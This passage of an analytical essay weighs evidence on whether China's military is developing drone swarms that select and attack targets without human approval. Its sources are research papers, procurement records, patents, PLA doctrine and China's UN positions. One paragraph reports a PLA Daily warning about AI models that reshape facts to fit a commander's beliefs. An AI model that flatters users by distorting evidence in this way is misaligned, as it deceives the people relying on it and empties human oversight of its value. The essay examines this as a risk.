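The claim about lost signals matters more for human control. Nobody can approve or call off an attack by a drone that has lost its link, so if it attacks, any human decision must have come before the link failed. An officer might have approved one particular radar site before launch, in which case the drone is not very different from a cruise missile. Or the officer might have approved an area and a type of target and left the drone to find a match, which would give it a good deal of autonomy. The engineers' statement fits both cases, and it also fits a reconnaissance flight with no attack.

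A small company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, comes closer to automating the choice of targets. It advertises a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" for small strike drones that a pilot steers through the onboard camera. The Foreign Policy Research Institute finds a civilian market for this hard to imagine and thinks the company is probably seeking PLA contracts. But the pilot may still select the target. The software may mark a truck on the screen and wait for the pilot to confirm it, or it may keep the drone on a truck the pilot has already picked after jamming cuts the video. With small changes, the same module could presumably make the drone attack the first truck it recognises, and an outsider would have trouble telling the versions apart.

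### From a publication to a weapons programme

Analysts have a reasonable case for treating Chinese military papers as signs of a programme. AMS takes its tasks from the Central Military Commission, so its researchers aren't entirely free to choose their subjects. When many military and industrial bodies write about the same problem, someone is probably funding the work.

Research papers are weak evidence of autonomy in weapons. University engineers in many countries publish swarm algorithms, and a method that divides a search area among drones works just as well for finding lost hikers. Military authors also write about what their own side lacks, so a surge of papers on coordination could mean that a programme is going well or that it is stuck.

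Procurement records avoid part of this problem because a buyer wrote them. For an article in Foreign Affairs, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of CSET analysed thousands of public PLA procurement requests from the past three years. According to The Decoder, they found that the PLA is testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and disinformation, and for acquiring targets on land, at sea and in space. They call the work's breadth and pace remarkable.

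This is much better evidence of weapons programmes than journal articles are, but a request doesn't show that anything was delivered, and the most sensitive projects presumably never appear in public notices. Target acquisition means finding and tracking a target, so a request for it doesn't show whether a person or the system decides to fire.

For the institute, the inference has nothing to start from, since no paper on swarms has a confirmed link to it.

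### From a demonstration to a fielded capability

A filmed flight is in one respect better evidence than a paper or a procurement notice, because it shows that the machine exists and flew. But viewers don't know how many attempts came before it. If a swarm completes its mission half the time, a crew that films three independent attempts has a 7 in 8 chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875), but the chance that the swarm works the first time a commander needs it is only 1 in 2. A swarm that performs convincingly on film may therefore be too unreliable to be a good weapon.

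PLA authors draw a similar distinction. In *以系统思维推进无人智能作战力量建设*, a PLA Daily article of 21 June on building unmanned forces, Du Jiyong, Zhang Hongwei and Zhang Yue (2026) describe a blockage between "technical feasibility" and "tactical effectiveness". They want evaluators to shift from asking whether a function works to asking whether it works against an opponent. Their proposed test conditions include strong jamming, cyberattacks, and difficult weather and terrain. Evaluators would measure how much of its task a system completes, what it contributes to the wider force, and how well it survives and recovers.

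This suggests that in mid-2026 the authors still saw the step from trial to useful weapon as a serious problem. It doesn't prove that the PLA has no such tests, because military writers often call for more of something that already exists.

The PLA may keep its best swarms off television, so an unimpressive broadcast doesn't prove that its capability is weak. That possibility is a good reason to be less certain that the capability is either weak or strong, but a demonstration still doesn't show that the PLA has fielded a swarm. Evidence of fielding would be a named unit that operates the swarm, a production order, or an exercise in which ordinary troops ran it without the developers.

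### From patents to the capacity to innovate

Chinese defence contractors, military institutes and universities with military ties have published at least 930 patent applications on swarm intelligence since the start of 2022, according to Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report. The figure for the United States was about 60, including at least ten filed by Chinese organisations.

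The common complaint that most Chinese patents are worthless isn't enough to dismiss the comparison. Even if nine out of ten of the Chinese applications had no value, 93 would remain, compared with roughly 50 American publications, excluding the Chinese filings.

The two totals also partly reflect filing habits, and they may not cover the same kinds of applicant. Chinese universities and companies have long had incentives to file, including subsidies and credit towards promotion. American defence companies may keep a method as a trade secret, and the US government can order an inventor to keep an application secret. An application may also never be granted, and patent examiners assess criteria such as novelty, not performance in combat.

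The number of patent applications is evidence that many people in China's defence sector work on swarms. To judge whether the sector can innovate, an analyst would also want to know how many of the applications led to patents, whether the owners kept paying the renewal fees, whether engineers elsewhere built on the methods, and whether any of the methods worked on real drones. The total is also national, so it doesn't show whether any of the inventions came from the institute.

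Patents on coordination are especially weak evidence about how targets are chosen. Matching drones to search areas is the same mathematical problem as matching drones to targets. An algorithm can solve it from a given list of targets, which an officer may have drawn up, without including any method for choosing them.

### From doctrine to machines that decide on attacks

PLA writing on swarms can sound like an argument for taking people out of decision-making. Du and colleagues call for cheap, expendable groups of machines that share what they see, make their own plans, regroup as conditions change and cooperate. These groups would saturate an enemy from several domains at once and disrupt its ability to observe and decide. Inbox.lv reports that a group of Chinese military theorists wrote in October 2024 that unmanned systems would become the main combat force and swarms the main way of fighting.

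An attack meant to outpace the enemy's decisions also leaves the attacker little time to decide, and if the enemy jams the communication links, humans can't approve strikes at all. A military that depends on swarms under those conditions would have a strong reason to let them fire without human approval, whatever its doctrine says about the role of commanders.

However, the same PLA Daily article also describes a role for people in command. Du and colleagues want to explore decisions that combine "data + algorithms + the human brain", and a style of command in which people and machines deliberate together (人机共商). They also list autonomous coordination among the technologies that China still has to master. They never say who approves an attack, so readers could quote the article as evidence for either autonomous attacks or careful control by officers, but it doesn't establish either.

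The article lists no employer for its three authors. The phrase "systems thinking" in its title is common in Chinese official writing, so it doesn't establish a link to the Systems Engineering Research Institute. Publication in PLA Daily makes the article an acceptable view within the military, but not an order.

PLA Daily has been more explicit about command in general, saying that AI can't take the commander's place. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, describes this as a promise the newspaper may no longer be able to keep. In June 2026 the newspaper also warned of a "severe threat" from AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*).

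That warning is some evidence that PLA writers don't trust AI blindly. It also exposes a weakness in human control. If a commander already believes that a convoy is hostile and the software arranges the evidence to fit that belief, the commander's approval adds little protection, even though a human is still in the loop.

### China's position at the United Nations

China's diplomatic position is less restrictive than it first sounds. In April 2018, at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, its delegation supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. China's position paper for the talks gave such weapons five basic characteristics:

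- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition, almost no weapon does. A swarm that selects its own targets but can be recalled would fall outside it, as would one that attacks only vehicles of a certain type. Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks without regard to the target, so a ban on such weapons would restrict China little.

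China's 2022 working paper is a little more demanding. It divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, with the same five characteristics, and acceptable ones, which stay under human control and which people can suspend at any time. That is close to having a human on the loop. Taken literally, the paper would rule out an armed swarm that keeps attacking after losing contact, which is one possible reading of CETC's boast about zero signal. But the paper is a diplomatic proposal, and no outside body checks how Chinese weapons behave when their links fail.

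### Would the Party delegate?

Some analysts infer human control from how the Communist Party runs its army. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First*, a November 2026 trade report based on a South China Morning Post story, counted at least four PLA Daily articles since 30 July on giving frontline commanders more freedom. Three of those articles are identifiable.

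The article of 30 July recommended mission command, in which a superior sets the objective and leaves the method to the subordinate. On 18 October Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin complained that troops in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level". They proposed that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards, though larger operations would stay under central command. On 2 November Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute, which is not part of AMS, described how Ukraine's Delta system lets a unit with prior authority strike targets in its assigned area without asking again.

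All three articles are about human decision-making. DroneXL notes that US analysts doubt the Party will let officers make decisions, and that in PLA units a Party committee oversees major decisions while the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. Jamestown's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* gives more weight to the PLA's desire for frontline commanders who can make their own plans within objectives set by their superiors. The two views are compatible, since an army can want officers to show initiative and still punish them when they do.

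The best argument for expecting human control is probably that a Party that won't trust a captain to fire without asking seems unlikely to trust a drone. But a leadership that doubts its officers' loyalty or judgement might prefer software, which has no politics of its own and follows rules written at headquarters. The rule Xu and Feng describe would be fairly easy to turn into code: attack this type of target, inside this area, until this time. The Party could tell itself that it had delegated nothing, because its own people had set the limits.

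On balance, PLA doctrine supports the inference that China wants swarms that can keep operating when commanders can't reach them. Those operations could plausibly come to include attacks within limits that an officer sets beforehand. The evidence falls well short of showing that China has already decided to let machines choose targets without such limits.

### Is China ahead or behind?

Analysts who are impressed by China's military technology mostly cite its inputs: the 930 patent applications, the thousands of procurement requests, and a drone industry in which small companies develop weapons parts alongside large state groups. These are good measures of effort. For cheap drones and their components, effort and industrial scale may matter more than elegant design, so these inputs shouldn't be discounted.

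Sceptics focus on the PLA as an organisation. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a study by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), finds that the PLA's culture discourages innovation and departures from official policy, which probably makes it harder for the PLA to adapt to changes in foreign wars. ISW adds that the PLA interprets those wars through its existing belief in intelligentized warfare and swarms. If so, PLA writers may treat every successful drone attack abroad as proof that they were right, and learn less from the failures.

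*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a report on whether the PLA is ready for battle, draws on interviews with military operators and officials from countries including the United States, Japan, India and Taiwan. Some of them had met Chinese forces at sea, in the air or on land. Their accounts are a useful check on Chinese publications, but these people see patrols and exercises, which reveal little about the software in an experimental swarm. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) singles out integration as the key to the PLA's goals. So the PLA could have excellent drones but still have trouble making them work with everything else.

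The disagreement may come more from the choice of documents than from the analysts' temperaments. For CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read dozens of Chinese journal articles and found defence experts worried about technical obstacles to military AI. The later study of procurement requests, with Probasco and McFaul, found remarkable breadth and speed. China may have improved between the two studies. It's also possible that experts write articles about unsolved problems, while procurement offices request technology they hope will work.
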